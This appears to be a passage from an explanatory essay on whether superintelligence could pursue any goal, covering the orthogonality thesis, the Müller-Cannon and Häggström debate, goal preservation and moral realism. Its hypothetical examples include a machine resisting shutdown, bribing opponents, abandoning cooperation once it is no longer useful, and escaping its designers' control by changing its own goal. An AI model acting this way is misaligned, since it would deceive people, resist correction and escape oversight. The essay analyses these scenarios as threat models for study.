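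Armstrong starts with AIXI. If we link its reward to the number of paperclips, it will pursue paperclips, and the same is true of any other goal we can measure. AIXI cannot exist, so he then imagines asking an agent like it to design a machine that could exist and would make as many paperclips as possible. With its unlimited intelligence, the agent would design the best paperclip-making machine our universe allows. That machine would still be possible even though its designer is imaginary.

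The argument shows that there is a best possible paperclip-making machine, but not that this machine would be very intelligent. If high intelligence required humane values, the best machine devoted to making paperclips might be rather stupid, and even an ideal designer could not improve it.

Armstrong's answer is that anyone who believes in such a limit has to accept some very strong claims. There must be a goal, which he calls G, such that:

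- no efficient machine with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a designer with unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail to build one;
- a highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years to try;
- a human society that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so;
- no training by reward, and no process of evolution, could produce an intelligent agent that pursued G.

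He acknowledges that these all follow from the first claim, so they are not separate evidence. They help us see how much that claim rules out. The example of a society is the most persuasive, since people have organised themselves effectively to build pyramids, win wars and sell sugary drinks. They would surely make a great many paperclips too if a government offered large enough rewards.

But those citizens would still have common sense and emotions, and most of them would make paperclips to earn money. Mitchell could accept the example without giving up the inseparability claim. The example challenges her separate assumption that minds with humanlike qualities would not pursue one objective at everyone's expense.

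Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder for her to answer. An oracle is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose we connect an oracle to a much simpler machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The simple machine asks the oracle what various actions would lead to, and takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. To deny this is possible, we would have to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would somehow stop making good predictions when a machine with the wrong goal used them.

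One weakness of the argument is that a simple machine might not think of the best actions to ask about. Another is that an oracle with humane values might refuse to answer. Still, today's AI assistants plan weddings, experiments and advertising campaigns for people whose goals have little in common, so their planning ability isn't tied to a single goal, although their developers train them to refuse some requests.

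Armstrong thinks it even less likely that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But he says his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though they make it more likely. He thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

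### From possible to likely

Many critics accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but object to what people infer from it. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so the name "orthogonality thesis" makes it easy to infer, wrongly, that a machine's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. The thesis claims only that any goal could accompany high intelligence. Since only a small fraction of all possible goals are good for people, readers who make this mistake may conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous.

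That conclusion would follow only if developers picked goals at random. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, but builders usually make houses because they are trying to. AI developers also usually try to build systems that people can live with. They may be much worse at their job than builders, in which case a disaster could still be likely because they lack skill or are in a hurry. But we cannot learn how skilled they are by counting possible goals.

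Defenders correctly reply that Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He treats prediction as a separate problem, and suggests predicting a machine's behaviour from what its designers can build into it, from any human mind it copies, or from instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal. But read this way, the thesis is much less useful to anyone who wants to know how worried to be. It contradicts the assumption that a clever machine must be kind, but does not establish how likely an unkind one is.

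### The obliqueness thesis

In a 2024 essay, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor objects to the idea that intelligence and goals are separate axes. She begins with two versions of the orthogonality thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. The weak version is essentially Bostrom's. The strong version is that no goal makes an intelligent agent harder to create, apart from the difficulty of computing how to pursue that goal. Taylor rejects the strong version and has doubts about the weak one. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents come to share the same goals as they become more intelligent. She calls the relationship oblique because she thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

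One of her arguments uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Perfectly consistent choices in a complicated world would take far more computation than any real agent can manage. Simple agents therefore have rather muddled preferences, and agents become more consistent as they become more intelligent, partly because others can exploit inconsistent agents, as the travel agent exploited Ana. So intelligence does affect values, but this argument concerns their form and not their content. A very intelligent agent might have highly consistent preferences about paperclips.

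Taylor also argues that we cannot always separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose Ben thinks rain is 50% likely. If it rains, he gives having an umbrella a utility of 8 and not having one a utility of 0. If it stays dry, he gives an umbrella 2 and no umbrella 6. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 3. Cara thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but she cares half as much about what happens if it rains, so her utilities for rain are 4 and 0, while her utilities for dry weather are the same as Ben's. For her, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of about 3.3, and leaving it has 2. Ben and Cara will both take the umbrella, and they would also agree in any other decision that depended on the same rain, as long as their utilities differed in the same way. Nobody could tell from these choices which of them thought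 rain was more likely and which cared more about getting wet.

Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, and Taylor thinks that if beliefs and values are partly interchangeable, it probably affects values too. This argument is suggestive, but she considers it weaker than her argument about consistency. We may be unable to separate Ben's beliefs from his values by watching him, but an engineer who built a machine with a separate utility function would know where to find it.

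Taylor's argument about concepts is more convincing. Agents have to express their goals in concepts, and more intelligent agents tend to have different concepts. An animal that cannot do mathematics cannot value an elegant proof. A machine with a much deeper understanding of physics might not find "paperclip" a natural category, and would have to decide which bits of bent metal counted. Taylor has seen no satisfactory way of translating every old goal into new concepts. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* claims that the orthogonality thesis is dead because some goals do not fit into simple models of the world. But this mainly excludes stupid agents with sophisticated goals, an exception Bostrom had already allowed for, whereas people worry about sophisticated agents with stupid goals.

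For limited agents, goals can also affect how much they learn. *Minetester intro*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes trying to train a simple agent to break wood in a game similar to Minecraft. Standard training did not work when the agent was rewarded only for breaking wood. The agent acted at random and hardly ever broke the right kind of block, so it had almost no successes to learn from. EleutherAI suggests that it would be better to reward the agent for exploring and developing skills, which would lead it to discover useful actions. In a game like this, an agent that valued exploration for its own sake might get further than one that valued only the final reward.

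Developers who reward curiosity during training may not be able to give the agent another goal afterwards, because trained systems do not always have a separate part that contains the goal. Our factory computer works out the consequences of every action afresh, so its utility function is easy to change. A system could use less computation by learning habits, like a commuter who turns left at the church without thinking, but those habits would be useless for any other goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the general point that keeping goals separate from the rest of a system takes extra computation. A reply to it points out that the thesis requires only that some possible AI has each goal, not that engineers can freely combine parts. These points can both be true, because an AI can be possible without being practical to build.

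Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, where 0 would mean that they move together completely. A commenter on her essay suggests 60. Neither number means much, and Taylor more or less admits this when she says it is unclear what question she is answering. She also says in the comments that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and she does not think superintelligences must be good. But if she is right that intelligence and values are closely linked, we should be sceptical of any plan to fix a machine's goals first and increase its intelligence later.

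### The cost of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, takes the objection further. It accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality, but argues that machines with narrow goals would tend to lose out to machines that valued intelligence for its own sake. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land.

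A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would have to learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals. It would also have to keep a clear idea of what a paperclip is as its understanding of the world changed, and reject self-improvements that threatened its goal. A rival that simply wanted to become more capable would not need to make all this effort. According to the essay, such rivals should therefore win in the long run. The result might still be terrible for people, but the universe would not be filled with paperclips.

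The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser would also want to become more capable, because that would help it make paperclips. It could put off making any until it had beaten everyone else. The essay says that it could behave this way, but that its motives probably would not survive endless competition and self-improvement.

How much this handicap matters depends on its size and the length of the contest. Suppose that looking after its goal slows a paperclip maximiser's growth from 10% to 9.9% a year. A rival that starts at the same size and grows at 10% will be only about 10% larger after a century, but about two and a half times as large after a thousand years. A small handicap could decide a very long contest between equals, but it would hardly matter if the paperclip maximiser started with a lead.

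The essay also considers the possibility that a machine with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might get so far ahead that it could stop anyone from competing with it. It answers that staying in control forever would be very demanding, because the machine would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and keep its own descendants loyal. Those demands give the machine a reason to stay intelligent, but not to change its goal.

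"Intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip", and a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake might spend resources on thinking when it needed them for defence. Evolution also doesn't always favour the most intelligent. One commenter points out that ants are enormously successful because they are so well suited to their surroundings, and that programs that use few resources and change quickly might similarly outcompete very intelligent ones.

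To its credit, the essay lists evidence that would count against it. In complex environments, agents with narrow targets might regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence, or increasingly capable models might keep their exact training goals even as their understanding of the world changed greatly. Until someone tests for these outcomes, the essay offers a plausible story about long-term competition, with no estimate of how much narrow goals would disadvantage an agent.

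*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests, more modestly, that reasoning might restrict how an agent pursues its final goal even if it can't supply that goal. A machine that needed other people's help, for instance, would have good reasons to keep its promises, but only for as long as it needed the help. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

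### Possible, feasible or likely?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that consistent preferences can have any content. An agent could therefore, without contradiction, make perfectly consistent choices and care only about paperclips. The theorem does not show that a superintelligence could lack instrumental rationality, because it describes agents whose choices are consistent.

AIXI defines a mathematically ideal way to pursue any goal we can turn into a reward. It may also be a counterexample to the inseparability claim. Its definition contains predictions and rewards but nothing like embarrassment or sympathy, yet no agent could score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. If we accept that measure, intelligence without humanlike emotions is possible. Mitchell could reject the measure, or object that AIXI has unlimited computing power and so never has to decide what to ignore. Any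 mind that could exist would have to decide this, and Heylighen thinks it would need values to do so.

The formal results do not establish that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is feasible. Armstrong's arguments, especially the one about oracles, make it plausible, but they are informal and assume that people can build a superintelligence. Taylor's objections suggest that some combinations of intelligence and goals would be much harder to build than others, but they do not show that any particular dangerous combination is infeasible.

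The formal results establish nothing about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have, because they don't cover how developers choose rewards, what machines learn from those rewards, or which machines people decide to keep using. Two people could accept every theorem here and still disagree about whether the first superintelligence will care about anyone.

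## Would a generally intelligent system revise its own goals?

The computer that manages the paperclip factory works out how to achieve whatever goal it has, but never evaluates whether the goal is a good one. People sometimes do reconsider their goals. A lawyer who has spent ten years trying to become a partner may decide that it isn't worth the trouble and retrain as a gardener. If a superintelligence can do all the thinking that people do, it should be able to reconsider its goals too, and a paperclip maximiser might then abandon its goal of making paperclips.

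Müller and Cannon use this idea to attack the usual argument that superintelligence could destroy us. They claim that the argument relies on two different concepts of intelligence, and that neither can support the whole argument. They do not claim that a superintelligence would be kind.

### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument like this:

1. We can realistically expect superintelligent AI, and people would not be able to control it.
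2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to the extinction of humanity.

They think both premises are true if we interpret each one charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. The claim about losing control goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than us at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one and soon leave us far behind. Such a machine has the same kind of general intelligence as we do, but more of it. The claim about goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns only instrumental intelligence.

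If the word changes meaning partway through the argument, the conclusion does not follow. The argument would have the same fault as "banks lend money, and this river has two banks, so this river lends money".

Müller and Cannon anticipate the objection that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is true of a generally intelligent machine. But if only the instrumental part of a machine's intelligence can serve any goal, the rest might still affect which goals the machine has. Similarly, a car's engine can take it in any direction, but that doesn't mean the driver is equally likely to go anywhere.

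The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If we choose general intelligence, it becomes doubtful that intelligence is compatible with every goal, because generally intelligent people reflect on their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize there were better things to do, and they see no reason why a superintelligence could not.

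If we choose instrumental intelligence instead, it becomes doubtful that we would lose control. AlphaGo and AlphaZero find better moves than any human player, but they pose no threat because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to learn about that world and how to use it. Müller and Cannon think this takes something like general intelligence, and that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world could also consider whether it should.

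### Frames

Müller and Cannon explain the difference with the idea of a frame, which is roughly everything a system treats as relevant to its problem. They take the word from the frame problem, which Heylighen also discusses. A chess program's frame is the board and the rules, while an adult playing chess with a small child has a wider one. The adult may let the child win, realising that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

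Their other example is an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders while staying alive, and the problem hardly changes for him. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that describing both as "problem solvers" misses the ability to move between frames, which is characteristic of general intelligence.

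The general can reconsider a goal, but her example does not fully support Müller and Cannon's argument. She gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult gives up a chess game because he cares more about the child. Each judges a narrow goal by a wider one they already have. To do what Müller and Cannon expect of a superintelligence, the general would have to ask whether the war was worth winning. She could do that too, since she presumably cares about peace, her country and her soldiers' lives, but a paperclip maximiser has no wider goal by which to judge making paperclips.

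Müller and Cannon illustrate their point with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, which has superhuman instrumental intelligence and the goal of winning at Go. People who fear such machines expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They seem to assume it could not realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that it should keep its promises, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon list four thoughts of the first kind and ten of the second. They ask why a program that can work out what is relevant would not see the relevance of reflecting on its goals, and they think the line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

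There is a principle behind the line, however. The thoughts that the program is supposed to have are all about what would help it win, and it can reach them by combining facts about the world with its original goal. But it cannot conclude from any number of facts about banks, power switches and opponents that something matters more than winning, unless it already cares about something else or there are reasons that apply to it whatever it cares about.

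The list of supposedly impossible thoughts also mixes facts with judgements. One such thought is that stabbing the opponent would hurt her and should therefore be avoided. A machine that hoped to manipulate people would need to know that stabbing hurts, and people who fear such a machine can accept that it would know this. The disagreement is about whether it would conclude that it should therefore avoid stabbing her.

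One online critic used a thought experiment to put readers in the program's position. Everyone you love is in a secret prison, and the people you see around you are simulations who feel nothing. The real people will go free if white wins a certain game of Go, but will be tortured forever if black wins. You would bribe the black player to lose without hesitation. If someone suggested that some things matter more than this game, you would fully understand the suggestion and think it was wrong.

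The story shows that an agent can understand every thought on the list and still behave as AlphaGo+++ does. But in the story you have an excellent reason to care about Go, so we can't conclude from it that a love of Go for its own sake would survive reflection.

In their replies to critics, Müller and Cannon said that, as they interpret the orthogonality thesis, an agent cannot consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. Their critics answered that an agent can consider anything without being motivated by it. The critics are right about Bostrom's wording, which concerns combinations of intelligence and final goals and does not limit what an agent can think about. Müller and Cannon also accepted that their first premise may be stronger than necessary. Most people who worry about superintelligence think only that it could escape our control, not that it definitely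 would.

### Häggström's four answers

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within a few months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and goes through the four ways Müller and Cannon had described in which a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals.

- **It might be unable to reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out. People can do it, and by definition a superintelligence can do all the kinds of thinking that people can.
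- **It might be able to reflect but never do so.** He is unsure about this. A superintelligence would certainly think hard about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. How often it would examine its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design. People seem to do this more than other animals do, which might suggest that a cleverer mind would do it more still, though he admits that this is a wild extrapolation.
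- **It might reflect but never revise its goals.** This is nearly his own view. He thinks revisions would be rare and would happen only in special situations.
- **It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones.** He rules this out too, because in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. A goal that never affected its actions would not be its goal.

He expects so few revisions because of an argument about goal preservation. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether protecting ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will nearly always produce more paperclips than switching, so it keeps its goal.

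Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine, which wants to protect ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its goal directly from its code, so lying is useless. It makes an offer. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser compares the two futures, sees that agreeing leads to more paperclips, and rewrites its own goal. (Häggström notes that the result depends on the theory of decision the machine follows. On one recent and controversial theory, it might refuse all such threats so that nobody had a reason to make them.)

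He then turns to the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly cannot have. Having a thought could mean being able to consider it or being able to come to accept it. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to accept. The more you know about the moon, the less likely you are to believe it is made of green cheese. If the machine rejects the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, its intelligence may be the reason, because for this machine "utility" means winning at Go, and killing everyone does not in itself lose any games.

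This last step is too quick. When a butcher and a vegetarian argue about whether eating meat is wrong, neither is talking about what would serve the butcher's goals. Müller and Cannon did not mean "negative utility" in that way either, and they explained in their replies that they meant pain and pleasure. Häggström has a better answer for this case. If the claim means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine could agree and kill everyone anyway, because its goal concerns Go, not pleasure. He admits that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, though he doubts there are any.

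Häggström also suggests that we are flexible about our goals because we do not know what we ultimately want. We try one way of life after another until something suits us, and other people can easily influence us. He thinks a paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows exactly what it wants, and that its nearest human equivalent is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This example partly counts against him, because many addicts hate their craving and go to great lengths to get rid of it, which is the sort of reflection that Müller and Cannon have in mind.

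### When does an agent keep its goal?

The argument for goal preservation predates this exchange. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed that some would want to change theirs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formulated the argument mathematically and looked for cases in which it fails. They concluded that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent's goal only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current goal.

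A small example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and can make ten a day. This morning it can either keep its goal or change it to baking cakes. It will make ten paperclips today in either case. Tomorrow it will make ten more paperclips if it has kept its goal, or 50 cakes if it has not. Here are three ways in which it might score the options:

| What the machine counts | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
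|---|---|---|
| Today's paperclips only | 10 | 10 |
| Paperclips on both days | **20** | 10 |
| Whatever it wants on each day | 20 | **60** |

A machine that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to choose either option. A machine that counts paperclips on both days keeps its goal, as Häggström expects. A machine that counts whatever its goal is at the time prefers to switch, and would have an even stronger preference for a goal it could satisfy by doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues warn that a highly intelligent system of this last kind might escape its designers' control by giving itself an easier goal.

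An engineer could build an extremely clever planner that scored the future in any of these ways, so high intelligence does not guarantee goal preservation. Häggström could reply that a paperclip maximiser by definition counts paperclips in the future as well as today. That is fair, but goal preservation then follows from the type of goal, not from the machine's intelligence.

The mathematical result also assumes a perfect decision-maker. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) points this out and analyses agents that make poor choices or have inaccurate knowledge, as real machines will to some degree. Such an agent might accidentally lose a goal it wanted to keep, for example by installing an improvement whose effects it had misjudged.

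Even an agent that plans well may sometimes have good reason to change. Bostrom, who calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity", gives four kinds of reason:

- Other agents may be able to see its goals. If nobody will trade with a machine that might cheat, it could benefit from really coming to value keeping its word, and letting others check.
- Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
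- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and hardly ever affect a decision, in which case it might delete that part.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss more cases like this. In one, a machine that expects blackmail gives itself an extreme aversion to giving in and makes sure potential blackmailers know. They conclude that a machine cannot keep certain goals in some environments. They count this as a counterexample only to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any goal can accompany any level of intelligence in every environment. The counterexample does not affect the weaker claim that each combination could exist in some environment.

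None of these cases gives Müller and Cannon quite what they want, except possibly the machine that already hoped to become compassionate. The paperclip maximiser accepts its captor's offer of a huge heap of paperclips because the deal serves its existing goal, not because it has discovered that ecosystems matter more than paperclips.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how common goal preservation would be if we knew nothing about what an agent wanted, and imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. It is easy to invent a case in which Sia should not protect her desires. Suppose she wants only to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button restores her original desire. She cannot satisfy that original desire at all without changing it.

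But Gallow finds that in many simple decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In one, she can keep her present desires and then choose whichever of two prizes, *a* and *b*, she likes better, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If we draw the value she puts on each outcome separately from the same range, each is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them two times out of three.

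Two out of three is a much weaker tendency than Häggström's "rarely or never". In Gallow's figures, Sia can have desires about her own desires, whereas Häggström considers a machine that cares only about paperclips. Their conclusions differ mostly because of these different assumptions.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

A more radical objection is that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) point out that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way.

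Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she paints half of it. That evening she could press a button that would preserve her goal, but she doesn't, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall and goes to the beach. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that she was never instrumentally irrational, because she did what her goal required on the first day and no longer had that goal on the second.

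In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic argues that Marian was irrational at the moment she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, the critic says, and she knew it would stay half-painted unless she kept wanting it, so keeping the goal was a necessary means to achieving it. Southan replies that an agent can use its present goal to take account of the future and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent no longer has that goal.

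Whether Southan is right depends on what having a goal involves. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, the critic's objection seems correct, because the wall will be unpainted whether or not she minds. If she wants only to achieve whatever goal she has each day, she has no reason to press the button. Another participant compares the first sort of goal with Gandhi's opposition to murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he cared about the victims, not about whether his future self would be satisfied.

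Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and does not predict that machines will abandon theirs. The paper claims only that rationality alone does not forbid abandoning a goal. Even if this is correct, it offers little reassurance, because a machine could easily hold much less admirable goals as firmly as Gandhi held his.

### Machines with several goals

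Häggström's argument is strongest for an agent with a single, precise final goal, which people don't have. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our final goals drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. Our goals can also be inconsistent, and we sometimes change them to make them more consistent. He gives the example of people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. They may be serving some deeper goal, such as becoming a person who cares about someone else. But they are knowingly giving themselves a new final goal, and we don't usually think they are irrational.

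The argument for goal preservation is weaker when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that what helps an agent achieve one of its goals may not help it achieve its goals as a whole. A machine that wants to finish a report has some reason to stop people from switching it off. If it also wants to do as its users ask, it has a reason to let them. We cannot tell what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives to each goal. The same is true of whether it will protect its goals from change. The lawyer could give up her ambition to become a partner without relying on any standard beyond her own goals, because that ambition conflicted with her friendships, her health and her love of being outdoors.

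Häggström could say that becoming a partner was only an instrumental goal, and that her real final goal, some overall balance of the things she cared about, did not change. This works if the balance already existed, but often it does not. Suppose the factory computer wants both paperclips and a clean river, but nobody has told it how many paperclips a clean river is worth. Running at full speed is best if the answer is less than 550, running at normal speed is best between 550 and 4,600, and shutting down is best above 4,600. However long the computer reflects, its existing goals do not determine the number. When it settles on one, it will have given itself a more precise goal than it had before, and it could not find out whether it had chosen correctly by counting paperclips or checking the river.

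Intelligence might even encourage this sort of revision. Omohundro argues that a system that improves itself will tend to make its goals explicit and express them as a utility function. But a muddled set of goals can usually be made consistent in several ways, and for the factory computer, one of those ways leads to polluting the river. Two equally intelligent machines that start with the same vague goals could end up with very different ones.

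This supports part of Müller and Cannon's case. A generally intelligent machine with a humanlike mixture of goals would probably revise them, perhaps a great deal, and a tendency to preserve its goals would not prevent this. But this does not show that every generally intelligent machine must have such a mixture. Bostrom's thesis requires only that some highly intelligent machine could have a single settled goal, and Müller and Cannon's argument does not rule that out.

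### Does the reply assume what it sets out to prove?

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not realise that ecosystems were more valuable than paperclips by some deeper standard, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, and then pursue that".

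This answer protects the claim that superintelligences rarely change their final goals, but if we treat every change as proof that the old goal was not really final, no machine's behaviour could count against the claim. The claim also stops being useful for prediction, because a machine that wants paperclips may behave for years exactly like one that wants paperclips only until it finds something better.

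Häggström acknowledges that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which his opponents dispute. A conditional version of his claim is still convincing. If a machine has a settled goal about the future, foresees the effects of changing it, and has no other standard by which to judge, it will normally keep the goal. But this does not establish whether the machines people actually build will meet those conditions.

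Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence could see that some goals are better than others, but they do not explain what would make them better. They also consider the possibility that no goal is better than any other. In that case, a system could not discover better goals by reflecting, and the orthogonality thesis would be true even of general intelligence. They object that people who took this view could not argue that human extinction was bad, except by their own private standards. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is sceptical about objective moral truth and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

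Critics then asked Müller and Cannon, who replied that they had no theory of this, whether an agent would need a fixed goal to judge its other goals. The question matters a great deal to their argument. If an agent does need a fixed goal, that goal is its real final goal, and reflection will not change it. If it does not, it must be able to respond to reasons that do not depend on what it wants. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons exist. Some theories base an agent's reasons on its desires and others on what is valuable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* explains.

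### What would it revise its goals to?

If Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would revise its goals, we would be safer only if the new goals were better for us than the old ones. They told critics that they assume the results of reflection would not be random. That is reasonable, but reflection that isn't random could still end badly, since a machine might reflect carefully and conclude that people were its jailers.

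Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might reach this conclusion. They do not advocate extinction, and they say it might not involve harming anyone. A critic added that the ability to revise goals could make a machine more dangerous, because developers who gave it good goals could not rely on it to keep them. A machine might also reflect on its goals too late. It could, for example, turn the galaxy into computers for playing Go before it wondered whether Go was important.

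Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a machine's goal could be pictured as a ball on a landscape. The ball moves as the machine reflects, and comes to rest when further reflection would not change the goal. If the orthogonality thesis holds for machines that reflect, the ground is almost flat, and the ball stays roughly where its makers put it. If all intelligent agents eventually agree about what is right, there is one enormous valley, and every ball ends up at the bottom. There could also be a moderate number of valleys. In that case, reflection might lead people who care about everyone's suffering to become vegetarians, but never turn an American nationalist into a Chinese nationalist.

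If there are several valleys, Müller and Cannon would be right that intelligent machines revise their goals, and Bostrom would be right that intelligence alone does not determine which valley they end up in. Developers would have to find out which valleys were good for people and make sure the machine started in one of them, because an arbitrary goal might not last.

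## Would moral knowledge change what a superintelligence wants?

If every intelligent agent that reflected on its goals ended up in the same valley, to use Armstrong's picture, something must have drawn them all there. Many people think that moral truth could do this. A superintelligence would know more about right and wrong than we do, just as it would know more physics, so it would want better things. Written out in steps, the argument is:

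1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right.

Philosophers call the first claim moral realism and the third motivational internalism. The conclusion doesn't guarantee moral action, because a smoker can have some motivation to quit and still smoke for 40 years. Häggström therefore uses a stronger version of internalism, in which knowing the moral truth compels an intelligent agent to act on it. He calls the full set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

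The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If moral realism is false, a machine could still learn what people mean by "wrong", but it might not care, like the Go program in Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon. If there are moral truths but the machine cannot discover them, it might believe something false and terrible and act on it. If internalism is false, the machine might know everything about ethics and use that knowledge only to predict people.

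Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% leaned towards internalism and 45% against it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Most specialists apparently reject at least one of the two views the argument needs, though their opinions don't settle the question.

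### Can reason move anyone by itself?

The third premise revives an old disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and by passions he meant desires as well as emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* sets out his three arguments.

Hume thought that reasoning tells us how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and what causes what. Neither kind of knowledge moves us unless we already care about something. If you learn that a mushroom causes vomiting, you will avoid it only because you dislike vomiting. Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a passion, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse and reason produces none. When reason seems to stop us from losing our temper, a calmer passion has done it. He also argued that passions cannot be false, because unlike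 beliefs they do not represent the world. If you are thirsty and wrongly think there is water in the jug, your thirst is not part of the mistake. Hume concluded that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. He would presumably have said the same of someone who would sacrifice the world for paperclips.

Hume thought that morality moves people, and he inferred that it must come from feeling and not from reason. Moral judgements cannot be beliefs that always motivate if, as Hume held, beliefs never motivate without a separate desire. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that some philosophers deny that moral judgements always motivate, while others reject Hume's theory of motivation. Anyone who argues that moral knowledge would reform a superintelligence needs moral judgements to be beliefs that always motivate, and so has to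 reject that theory.

Kant rejected this part of Hume's philosophy. He held that reason can "of itself, independently of anything empirical, determine the will". He also thought morality comes from the rational nature we share with every other finite rational being, and a machine might be such a being. The basic moral law, in his view, is to act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. Suppose I borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. My plan works only because lenders trust promises, and they would stop trusting them if everyone did the same, so I cannot will that everyone follow my principle.

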